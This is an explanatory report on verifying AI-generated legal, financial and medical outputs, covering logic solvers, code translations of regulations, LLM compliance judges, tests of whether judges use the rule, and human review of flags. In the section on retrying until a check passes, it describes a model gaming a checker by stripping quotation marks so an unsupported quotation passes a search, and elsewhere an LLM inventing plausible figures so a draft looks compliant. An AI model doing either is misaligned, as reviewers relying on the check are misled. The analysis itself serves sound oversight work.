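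*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares the LLM's formula with formulas from a separate source, a grammar that linguists built by hand. The program parses the English sentence with this grammar and derives the meanings the grammar allows. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. A solver then tests whether the LLM's formula is logically equivalent to any of these readings. If it is, the program certifies the formula. If none match and the program has searched all the readings it can handle, it rejects the formula. Otherwise it abstains.

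FOL-Proof correctly classified all 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas in a test where half the pairs contained a deliberate error. The best LLM judge in the comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only 49.9% of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so the gap might be smaller with a current model.

Clark and Katz also let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All of the program's answers were then right, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three benchmarks. Without this restriction, it answered more questions in two of the three benchmarks, and 85% to 99% of its answers were right.

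A single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem, so coverage shrinks quickly as the number of rules grows. If FOL-Proof certified each sentence independently with 95% probability, a problem with 20 sentences would pass about 36% of the time.

FOL-Proof isn't ready for most policies. Clark and Katz tested it on logic benchmarks written in simple English, but a long sentence can have thousands of possible parses. FOL-Proof's logic also has no arithmetic, so it couldn't express the leave policy.

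A sentence can also have a grammatical reading that nobody intends. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of a sentence of the form "some A is not P". Given a rule that some employees are not eligible, it could use the same reading to certify a formula that makes every employee ineligible.

### Code-as-Auditor: turning regulations into programs

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) translates whole regulations into code. GPT-5 turns each article into a short program with three parts: when the article applies, what counts as compliance, and how the article affects other articles, for example by creating an exception. An LLM verifier scores each draft on criteria such as logical completeness, and GPT-5 revises it up to ten times. For each new case, a smaller model answers a checklist of questions about who did what, when and where. The code then determines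 which articles the organisation violated.

In one example, a Korean agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but didn't disclose this on its website until October 2021. An LLM that judged the case directly called this compliant because the agency had disclosed the details. But Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) requires that people be able to look up such details at any time. The checklist included an item on whether the agency had disclosed them in June 2020, and the code flagged a violation.

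The researchers tested the system on three regulations. The precision figures are approximate, calculated from recall and F1:

| Regulation | Cross-references per article | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.61 | 84.5% | 98% | 90.7% |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 0.80 | 74.7% | 52% | 61.2% |
| PIPA | 1.12 | 80.0% | 42% | 55.3% |

More than half of the violations the system reported under PIPA were ones the regulator hadn't found. The system performed worse on laws whose articles refer to each other more often, but the test cases also differed between laws. The PIPA test used 406 real decisions by the Korean regulator, while the benchmark for the two EU laws mixed court cases with privacy policies and invented scenarios.

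The code did better than four other ways of representing rules, but on two US tests it beat the best LLM that judged compliance directly by only 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

More rounds of verification didn't always help. On PIPA, F1 was 16.3 points lower at 14 rounds than at 10. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop certifies that the decision procedure is well formed, but not that the code preserves the meaning of the law.

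### Exceptions and changing rules

Suppose the company adds a sentence to its leave policy: "Employees returning from parental leave may carry over up to 10 days." A person would read this as an exception to the five-day limit. In standard logic, adding a rule never cancels an earlier one, so *c* ≤ 5 still applies to everyone. An employee who correctly carries over eight days after parental leave would get the result Impossible. Someone has to rewrite the original rule to exclude employees returning from parental leave.

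An and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem with Ryanair's policy. The policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel if their flight operated, but a later section allows exceptions. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the system returned Impossible and listed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers knew what to fix. If the software had failed to extract the exception, the solver's result would have contradicted the correct answer without showing that a rule was missing.

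AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* advises developers to rewrite unconditional statements as if-then rules, except for limits that always hold, such as the rule that an account balance can't be negative. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, handles exceptions more directly because, as An and colleagues explain, its logic is built around general cases and exceptions, like the law itself. But someone has to write the law in Catala first, whereas AWS's system starts from an ordinary document.

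The logic must also account for changes to the rules. AWS customers deploy a fixed version of their rules, so if the company cuts its leave to 22 days, the checker will keep proving that employees have 25 until someone deploys an update. Some questions still require old versions. Parliament has amended the British Nationality Act many times, and whether someone born in 1990 became a citizen at birth depends on the law in force then. A checker for such questions needs the rules for each period and a date that determines which apply.

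In June 2026 AWS introduced software that diagnoses failed tests and proposes changes to the rules, which a user has to approve. This could speed up rule updates if someone also updates the tests. Otherwise, a correct new rule will fail an old test, and the proposed fix could bring back the old rule.

### Vague terms

Some rules can't be translated exactly into logic. "Reasonable notice" might mean two weeks for a planned holiday and an hour for a family emergency. AWS asks for documents with clear, unambiguous rules, but a company can't rewrite a statute that uses the word "reasonable".

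One solution is to replace the term with a number, such as 14 days. The solver can then test the rule, but the rule has changed, because an employee who gave ten days' notice might satisfy the original policy and fail the encoded one. A number works best as a safe harbour, meaning that 14 days or more always counts as reasonable and a person reviews anything less.

Another is to make the term a true-or-false variable, such as *noticeWasReasonable*, and let the solver check everything else. The British Nationality Act requires people who apply for naturalisation to be "of good character", and a program can take this as an input but can't derive it from other facts. In an automated checker, the input may come from the LLM that translates the answer. If the chatbot writes "since you gave reasonable notice, you can take the leave", the LLM may set the variable to true. The solver then proves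 that the employee can take the leave, although nobody has judged whether the notice was reasonable. A safer design would accept such a value only from a person and otherwise leave the conclusion open.

Some uncertainty comes from unclear drafting and can be resolved by choosing an interpretation. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers might get a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it wasn't clear whether this included passengers who had travelled anyway. Only someone who knows what the airline intended can settle that, and the encoded rule should record the decision.

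Code can still help with vague terms by separating the vague part of a rule from the rest. PIPA requires organisations to notify people of a data breach "without delay". In one case in Kim and colleagues' study, an organisation waited for the results of an investigation and notified people shortly afterwards. GPT-5 accepted this, but Code-as-Auditor counted from when the police first reported the breach, four months earlier, and found a violation. Four months is an easy case, but someone would still have to decide whether a delay of four days breaks the rule.

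## Using a language model to apply the rules

A firm can give a second language model the text to check and the rule as written, rather than translated into logic, and ask whether the text complies. This works even for vague rules. If the firm asks whether a four-day delay breaks a duty to notify people "without delay", the model will give an answer and a reason.

With a language model, the firm also doesn't have to write its rules as code. When the policy changes, someone replaces the policy text given to the model. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its checker for AI-written financial answers can adapt to an institution's own policy from the policy documents alone.

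But general-purpose models aren't necessarily good at applying rules. Dou and colleagues' test has 1,020 pairs of questions and AI-written answers, which financial experts labelled using categories drawn from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. The best general-purpose model had an F1 score of 64% on the answers, while FinGuard, a much smaller model trained for the task, had 85%. The comparison favours FinGuard because its training examples came from the same process as the test. In 2.9% of the pairs, a harmless question received an answer that broke a rule, so screening only the questions would miss some violations.

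### Repeatability and proof

A solver always returns the same result for the same formulas, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. This can happen even at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make the model always choose the most likely next word. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models judge whether AI agents' actions complied with a written safety policy. When they repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, verdicts differed between runs 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was about as inconsistent as GPT-5.4-mini, at 6.3%.

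Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their meaning, also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this normal variation. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such effect.

When a language model judges the same material twice, the overall score can stay stable while individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A firm that uses a model to approve or reject documents depends on the verdict for each one.

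The variation may come mostly from borderline cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar test of 50 comparisons, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 40. A firm could therefore run each check several times and send cases with split verdicts to a person, although this multiplies the cost.

The firm also gives up the proof a solver can provide by listing the rules that establish its result. A model's explanation may have little to do with its verdict. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested Latent Policy Guard, a model built to apply whatever policy it receives. It cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but when they replaced that clause with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

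### What happens when the rule is missing

In October 2026, the same team published a broader test, *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). It gave five open models 3,946 cases from 20 fields, including EU data protection, money laundering and Reddit's platform policy. The cases came from *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), which used a web-search agent to collect 106,009 real cases. In about half of the sampled cases, someone had broken the rule.

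Each model received the first 300 characters of the rule and a description of the case, and answered "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". The researchers then changed only the rule, in three ways:

- **Deleted:** they left the rule blank.
- **Swapped:** they inserted a common rule from a different field.
- **Negated:** they changed "must" to "must not" and "shall" to "shall not", skipping rules with neither word.

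Across the five models, verdicts changed in 5.3% of cases after deletion, 8.2% after a swap and 7.0% after negation.

| Model | Changed when deleted | Changed when swapped | Changed when negated | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
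| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general-purpose models were about 90% accurate with the rule, and two of them scored slightly higher without it. An accuracy figure therefore can't show whether a checker used the rule.

Llama Guard, by contrast, is a filter for 14 kinds of harmful content, and the researchers put the compliance rule in place of one of those categories. It labeled nearly every case compliant, so its verdicts had little room to change. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) also found that safety filters did poorly at checking policy compliance, while a small model trained for that task reached 90.1% accuracy.

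The low rates don't prove that the models ignored the rules. Sadhu and colleagues caution that many cases were easy to judge from the facts alone. If a hospital sells patient records to an advertiser, a model that learned about privacy law in training can recognize the violation without being given the rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the team found that in the same collection, a program that only counted words and was never given the rule ranked a random violation above a random compliant case about 93% of the time.

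Easy cases explain the results for swapped rules less well. Selling patient records rarely breaks a rule about money transfers, so a checker that applied only the rule it was given should have cleared most of the violations, or nearly half of all cases. The general-purpose models changed only 8% to 12% of their verdicts, but the prompt didn't include an option to answer that the rule didn't apply.

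As a control, Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these, at most 5% of the sample. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in this group, and the researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when it decides the outcome.

The control is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose cases where removing the rule had already changed the verdict, and an irrelevant rule would often have the same effect as no rule. Only Llama-3.1-8B's rate was clearly higher than chance, given its mix of answers. Negating the rule, which tests whether a model's verdict depends on what the rule requires, changed just 33% to 52% of the verdicts.

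The experiment has other limits. Cutting the rules to 300 characters may have removed the clause that mattered, and the models date from 2024. The results also vary with the material. On questions about contracts, where the answer depends more on the exact text, the three changes altered an average of 32% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts.

Newer models seem to respond more to the rules. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. All but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have.

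### Running the deletion test on a checker

The deletion test needs no answer key and no access to the model's internals. An organisation can run it on any checker that lets it edit the rule:

1. **Collect realistic cases.** Sadhu and colleagues used about 200 per field, half of them violations. For a checker of AI outputs, the cases should be AI outputs.
2. **Run them twice without changes,** using the full text of the rule. The share of verdicts that differ is the background rate.
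3. **Delete the rule and run them again,** leaving everything else the same. Then repeat with a swapped rule and a negated one.
4. **Compare the results with the background rate.** If 7% of verdicts change after deletion and 6% change anyway, the rule made almost no difference.

There is no standard pass mark. A low rate is less worrying for a well-known law than for a firm's own policy, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. If a bank caps debt payments at 40% of income and its checker gives the same verdicts without the cap, either every case was far from the limit or the checker isn't applying it.

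To tell these apart, the bank can use the crossed design from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, which pairs two opposite rules with two cases. For example:

| | Firm deletes records after 7 years | Firm deletes records after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete records within 5 years" | Violation | Compliant |
| "Keep records for at least 5 years" | Compliant | Violation |

A checker that always objects to keeping data for a long time gets two of the four right. To get all four right, a checker has to combine the rule with the facts. Guessing would get all four right in one set out of 16.

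The researchers built 200 such sets. A small general-purpose model that had to answer in one word got none completely right. When it could reason step by step first, it solved about 74% of a sample of 40. That result comes from a single run with one prompt, but a firm can easily try the same change on its own checker. Asking for a quotation doesn't seem to be enough. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, telling models to copy out the relevant clause before answering didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy.

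### The loan study

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype that Voboril built at Erste Bank in Austria to check applications for company loans. The study used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on real files.

The model first extracted each requirement that an application could meet or break from the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending guideline. It stored the rules in ordinary language, with any conditions and exceptions in separate fields. Five runs produced 34 to 36 rules each, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five. Voboril used the 36 that appeared in at least three runs.

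The model discarded any requirement it couldn't match to information in the sample applications. This excluded rules about internal procedures, but it could also exclude valid rules that the samples didn't cover.

Voboril then ran the 36 rules on 11 real applications, which made 396 checks:

| Result | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant, or rule doesn't apply | 290 | 73.2% |
| Policy exception | 41 | 10.4% |
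| Non-compliant | 38 | 9.6% |
| Missing information | 25 | 6.3% |
| Manual review required | 2 | 0.5% |

A policy exception is a departure from the guideline that the bank may allow if the application documents it. The checker marked 11 of the 13 known exceptions in the 11 applications. It identified one of the other two but returned "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. The other exception was that the loan had no covenants, which are promises by the borrower such as keeping debt below a certain level. The checker missed it because the application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to.

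The checker also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral. In one application, it determined from the company's turnover that a shorter form was required instead of the full environmental and social questionnaire, and correctly flagged the shorter form as missing.

Documents the checker couldn't see affected the results. The guideline refers to 38 other documents, which Voboril left out of the project, and most of the "missing information" results came from such references. The checker also marked one application as non-compliant because it had no industry risk analysis. Voboril counts this as correct, since the analysis wasn't in the files the model received. But those files were incomplete and the bank may have had the analysis elsewhere, so "not in the files provided" would have been a safer result than "non-compliant".

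The checker's precision is unknown because an expert reviewed only selected findings. Some of the flags were wrong. Voboril writes that the system tends to flag too much, and considers this better than missing violations. On average, a reviewer would have to look at nearly ten results per application that aren't marked "compliant", though several might concern the same problem.

### From staff files to AI drafts

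Bank staff prepared these applications. If an AI system had drafted them, the same rules would apply, and the checker would still lack the same documents.

However, the checker might not find gaps as well in applications drafted by an LLM. A person who lacks a figure may leave the field blank, which the checker can notice, but an LLM may fill it with a plausible number. The application would then appear to comply with the lending policy, because the checker compares it with the rules and not with the borrower's accounts. A bank would have to check the figures against its records first. The checking model might also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

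*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested models on AI-written documents. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and three legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to comply with an article of the EU AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 excerpts. The model o3-mini rated 54.2% of the 120 excerpts higher than the experts did and 1.7% lower.

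Even close agreement with the experts doesn't prove that a model applied the Act. The experts agreed only moderately with each other. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a word-counting program with no access to the Act separated violations from compliant texts very well, possibly because GPT-4.1 mini used different words in the two kinds of text.

### One model or two

*Are Two LLMs Better Than One?* (Mishra, Li and Girdhar, 2026) uses AIReg-Bench to test LRBTC, a system developed with the drug company Roche for quality control of pharmaceutical content. The system is named for the five areas it checks: language, regulatory, brand, technical and content structure.

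LRBTC first narrows the rules by country, use and topic. Two models then check the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "teacher", runs at a low temperature for consistency, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "student", runs at a high one for more varied answers. Each flag includes the rule number, the passage that broke the rule and a suggested correction. The teacher reviews the flags, and a person settles any remaining conflicts. In a pilot, the average request cost about two cents.

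| | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.7% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| False positive rate | 65.6% | 56.2% |
| F1 | 75.1% | 83.0% |

The two-model system did better on every measure, but still wrongly flagged more than half of the compliant texts. Of the 120 texts, 80 contained violations, so a checker that flagged everything would have had perfect recall, 66.7% precision and an F1 of 80%. That F1 is higher than Gemini's alone and close to the two-model system's.

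The figures are also approximate. If the system flagged 78 of the 80 violations, as Mishra and colleagues report, a precision of 72.1% implies about 30 false flags. With 40 compliant texts, the false positive rate would be 75%, not 56.2%.

The second model's contribution is also unclear. Mishra and colleagues credit the improvement to the two models together with human oversight, and they don't compare this setup with running Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. The test covered the EU AI Act, not drug promotion, so it doesn't show how well LRBTC applies pharmaceutical rules.

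A student model from another company caught fewer of Gemini's mistakes in a test on 60 texts. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced recall from 95.0% to 63.9% and precision from 64.4% to 49.4%. The test was small and used an old model, so it doesn't settle whether mixing models from different companies helps.

### Choosing between the methods

A firm can use each method for the part of a check that it suits. For a loan application, a lookup could confirm the borrower's income, a solver could apply the 40% cap on debt payments, and a language model could judge whether the explanation of the loan's purpose is adequate.

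| Method | Input | Repeatability | Typical miss | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | An item that a database can match, such as a citation or a pair of drugs | Same result until the database changes | A real source that doesn't support the claim, or a drug interaction that isn't listed | Update the database |
| Formal logic | Encoded rules, plus facts and a conclusion translated from the output | Same result for the same formulas, but an LLM's translation can vary | An error that depends on a condition or exception lost in translation | Re-encode and retest the rules after each change |
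| Model judgment | The rule and the text in ordinary language | In Weng and colleagues' test, 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts differed between identical runs | A violation that sounds harmless, or that depends on the exact wording of the rule | Replace the rule text, and retest after each change of rule or model |

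## Errors that pass, and how many flags are false

An invented case is one of the easier mistakes to catch in AI legal work. In November 2026, Hicks published Free Law Project's list of four kinds of mistake and what catches each:

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | A case that doesn't exist | CourtListener's free citation lookup |
| Misstated case | A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case |
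| Bad law | A real case that a later court overturned or set aside | A commercial citator |
| Weak argument | A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Language models can now do some of the reading in the second row, though they miss many errors. No software reliably does the job in the fourth. Other fields have similar mistakes, including some that the list leaves out:

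| Mistake | Example in medicine | Example in finance | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A hospital discharge summary leaves out a penicillin allergy | A report on a company leaves out a pending lawsuit | A list of what the document must contain |
| True fact, wrong person | The standard dose, for a patient who needs half | A tax relief for residents, offered to someone who lives abroad | The person's own record |
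| Outdated reference | A recommendation that a newer one has replaced | Last year's limit on pension contributions | A record of which version is in force |
| Poor judgment | An operation that a frail patient wouldn't want | A loan to a firm that meets every ratio but has only one customer | Someone who knows the patient or the borrower |

### What the text leaves out

A checker starts by splitting the output into items, so it never tests anything that the output doesn't mention. If a discharge summary lists four drugs correctly but omits the patient's allergy, the checker confirms all four and raises no flag. A solver has the same limitation. If a chatbot correctly states that an employee has 25 days of leave, a solver will prove that statement even if the chatbot doesn't mention that the days expire in March.

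To catch an omission, the checker also needs a list of what the text should contain, which a written rule can provide. In Voboril's loan study, the checker could report a missing questionnaire because the bank's guideline required it.

Some rules require a document to include every item of a certain kind without listing the items. For example, American ethics rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions they know of that directly contradict their client's position. Nobody can list those decisions in advance, so a checker would have to research the legal question and then see whether the brief mentions the decisions it found.

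The list of items to check for can also come from the source documents. Software could go through a patient's record and check whether the summary mentions each allergy, drug and diagnosis. But a good summary leaves out most of the record, so unless someone decides which entries have to appear, the checker will flag hundreds of sensible omissions.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, wrote such lists for its Legal Agent Benchmark. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks that give an AI agent an instruction and a client's documents and ask for a finished piece of work, which must meet all of the task's pass-or-fail criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that there is no partial credit because one missed risk could ruin a deal, so a memo that catches eight of ten material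 risks isn't 80% useful.

When the testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.08%. A model can score this low even if it meets most of the criteria. If a task had ten criteria and a model had a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 35% of the time. The criteria can also cover mistakes other than omissions. A law firm that receives an AI memo about a new deal has no list of that deal's risks to check it against.

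### True statements that don't fit the case

The Montreal Convention's two-year limit applies only to international journeys, while New York generally allows three years for injury claims. Suppose a chatbot cites the treaty and tells someone hurt on a purely domestic trip in New York that she has two years to sue. The treaty exists and contains that limit, so the answer would pass both an existence check and a support check that uses only the cited article.

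To catch this, a checker has to compare the facts of the case with the conditions under which a source applies, so it needs both in a usable form. If the passenger never mentioned her route, the checker should ask for it instead of approving the answer.

Outdated references pass for a similar reason. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues medical recommendations, said people in their sixties with a raised risk of heart disease could decide for themselves whether to start daily aspirin. In 2022 it advised against starting for anyone aged 60 or over without heart disease. An AI summary that cites the 2016 advice would still be citing a real document accurately.

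Citators are designed to catch this kind of mistake in case law. In medicine, a checker can look for retraction notices, but it would miss this mistake because the panel replaced the 2016 advice without retracting it. To catch it, the database would have to link each recommendation to its replacement, and the checker would have to follow that link even when the old document matches perfectly.

### Weak arguments

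Harvey also ran the tests of AI-written briefs that Hicks describes, using opinions from CourtListener and federal cases from RECAP, Free Law Project's archive of court records. In part of the testing, the models could search CourtListener. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, made needless concessions, and dropped strong arguments. Harvey has a commercial interest in the subject. Hicks gives no error rates, so her account doesn't show how often these mistakes happen.

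A citator could catch the decisions that courts had set aside. For the other two problems, a model could list the arguments in the earlier filings, if those are available, and mark the ones missing from the new brief. It could also list every point the brief concedes. A lawyer would still have to decide whether each omission or concession was a mistake, because good lawyers drop arguments and concede points on purpose.

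### How many flags are false

Suppose an LLM drafts 1,000 citations and 50 of them give the wrong page. If a checker has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, and *w* of *n* citations are wrong, then

precision = *rw* / (*rw* + *f*(*n* − *w*))

The table applies this formula to the rates that Verma measured on court opinions, first with 50 wrong citations and then with five:

| Checker | Wrong citations | True flags | False flags | Precision | Errors missed |
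|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 30 | 332 | 8% | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 50 | 30 | 124 | 19% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 18 | 39 | 32% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 50 | 26 | 48 | 35% | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 3 | 347 | 0.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 130 | 2% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 2 | 41 | 4% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 5 | 3 | 51 | 5% | 2 |

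With 50 wrong citations, a reviewer using GPT-4o would follow up 12 flags for every error found, compared with three for Claude Opus 4.6. At five minutes per flag, the reviewer would spend about 30 hours in total with GPT-4o and just under five with Claude.

GPT-4o's flags are still better than a random selection. A reviewer who picked 362 citations at random would expect to find 18 of the 50 errors, while GPT-4o's 362 flags include 30. But Claude's flags include 18 errors among only 57 citations. GPT-5.4 with reasoning catches as many errors as GPT-4o and raises fewer than half as many false flags, so there is little reason to choose GPT-4o.

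With five wrong citations, the checker raises a tenth as many true flags but about as many false ones. Its precision therefore drops when a firm improves its drafting.

A citation that passes the check is also only slightly less likely to be wrong than one that nobody checked. In the example with 50 errors, a citation has a 5% chance of being wrong before the check. That chance falls to 3.1% if GPT-4o doesn't flag it and to 3.4% if Claude doesn't. Verma warns that missed errors create false reassurance.

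These figures depend heavily on the type of error. Claude caught 99.2% of the citations that Verma had replaced with an unrelated case. If all 50 errors were of that type, Claude would raise 50 true flags and 39 false ones, a precision of 56%.

Some of the flags counted as false may be correct. Verma treated the original citations as right, but people make citation errors, as Liu and colleagues found in older briefs. This probably doesn't change the result much. Even if 1% of the citations Verma treated as correct were wrong and Claude caught every one, about three-quarters of the flags counted as false would still be false.

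### What a second check adds

If one check misses 40% of errors and another misses 60%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 24% get past both. In general, two checks with recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ leave this share of the errors:

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

The formula holds only if the misses are independent, meaning that an error missed by the first check is as likely as any other to be missed by the second. For GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts that 12 or 13 of the 50 wrong pages would go uncaught. If Claude caught only errors that GPT-4o also caught, 20 would go uncaught. If the two caught as few of the same errors as possible, only one or two would. The recall figures alone can't show which number is closest.

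Checkers are likely to miss many of the same errors, because some errors are harder for every checker. Suppose half of the 50 errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two checkers catches 95% of the easy ones but only 25% of the hard ones. Each checker then has a recall of 60%, and the formula predicts that eight errors will remain, but about 14 would, nearly all of them hard. Verma's wrong pages may be hard errors of this kind, since models tend to accept a page that discusses the right topic.

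*AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), a press release from the legal AI company Descrybe, reports a test of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice questions from a practice bar exam. Each model missed 13 to 23 questions, for 52 wrong answers in total. Two or more models missed the same question in 11 cases, and all three did in one of them.

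Descrybe's figures don't support treating the models as independent, although it describes their errors as "largely unpredictable and non-overlapping". Two or more models missed the same question 11 times, compared with about four times if they had failed independently, as the formula assumes. Comparing models would still have exposed many of the errors, because on 29 of the 40 questions that any model missed, the other two were right. Descrybe was promoting its own product, which it says answered all 200 questions correctly, and it tested the models on exam questions rather than citations.

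A shared component makes the overlap worse. Two checking tools that send the same question to the same model will usually make the same mistakes, even if different companies sell them. If a drug interaction is missing from Micromedex, it may also be missing from Drugs.com, which draws on Micromedex. If a model checks its own draft, any misunderstanding that caused an error can also cause the model to approve that error.

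Combining different kinds of check works better, provided each can detect the error in question. A lookup that compares only case names and numbers detects no wrong pages, so adding it to Claude would still leave 32 of the 50 undetected, however well it detects invented cases.

A second check also adds false flags. A reviewer who follows up everything that either GPT-4o or Claude flags will have between 332 and 371 false flags. Following up only what both flag would reduce that to at most 39, but would find at most 18 errors.

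### Retrying until the check passes

Software can send a failed output back to the model and repeat the check until the output passes. Mellea, the framework behind Georgia Tech's citation checker, works this way. The method is useful when the rules cover everything that matters, as they can when checking a date's format. When they don't, retrying removes the errors the check detects but leaves the ones it misses.

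Suppose software replaces every citation that GPT-4o flags with a new draft, and repeats this until GPT-4o flags none. If each new citation also has a 5% chance of giving the wrong page, about 31 of the final 1,000 will be wrong. If a person had checked the original flags and corrected the errors, 20 would be wrong. The other 11 come from the replacements, most of which weren't needed, because 332 of the 362 flagged citations were correct. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the checker, retrying would leave about 34 errors, compared with 32 after human correction.

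The final document would have no flags. Running the same checker again would reveal little because it has already missed every remaining error, so finding out how many are left would require a different check.

Retrying is most dangerous when no correct answer exists. Suppose a lawyer asks for a case that supports a claim, and there isn't one. Every citation that the model proposes is then wrong, so the only way to pass is for the checker to miss an error. If it catches a share *r* of such errors and each attempt is independent, the chance that a wrong citation passes within *k* attempts is

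1 − *r*ᵏ

A checker with a recall of 60.6% has a 92% chance of letting at least one error through within five attempts. Even a checker that catches 95% of errors has a 64% chance of letting one through within 20 attempts.

The model may also learn from the checker's feedback how to avoid the test. If a text search reports that a quotation isn't in the source, the model can remove the quotation marks. The sentence then passes the search, although the source still doesn't support it.

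A developer can limit the damage by capping the number of attempts and allowing "no supporting source found" as an answer. The software should also keep the rejected drafts, so a reviewer can see if a citation passed only on, say, the fifth attempt.

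## What human reviewers do with the results

A flag prevents an error only if someone acts on it. Most of the evidence on how people respond to flags comes from hospitals, where software has long checked the prescriptions that doctors write. Like hospital staff, reviewers of AI outputs must decide which flags matter and notice mistakes that the software missed.

### Four ways to involve a reviewer

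A checker can pass on its results in several ways:

- **Block:** The software holds the output until someone changes it. This makes a flag hard to ignore, but a false flag also stops correct work.
- **Flag:** The software shows a warning, and the reviewer can continue anyway.
- **Send to a specialist:** Someone with more expertise, such as a pharmacist, decides. This works only if the specialist has time to look.
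- **Show the evidence without a verdict:** The software displays the source beside the statement. The reviewer has to read every item, because nothing marks the suspicious ones.

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai combines the first three. Its software compares each prescription with rules taken from drug labels, clinical guidelines and other sources. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that it flagged in 2024:

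| Level of the flag | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Reminders had almost no effect. But the type of problem also mattered, so the difference between the levels may not come only from what doctors had to do. Doctors went ahead with 98% of the prescriptions flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis, but only 32% of those flagged for dose or frequency. One nasal spray accounted for 37% of all the prescriptions stopped that year, and the pharmacists had revised its dosing rule for children in April. The study also counts every flagged prescription as irrational, so its figures measure how often doctors followed the software's advice without testing whether that advice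 was right.

The hospital's pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of the flagged prescriptions. If a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning while a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went through. About a fifth of these reviews timed out, and treating no answer as approval offers little protection when the pharmacist is busy. Doctors could also reject a pharmacist's objection, and they rejected 60 of 220.

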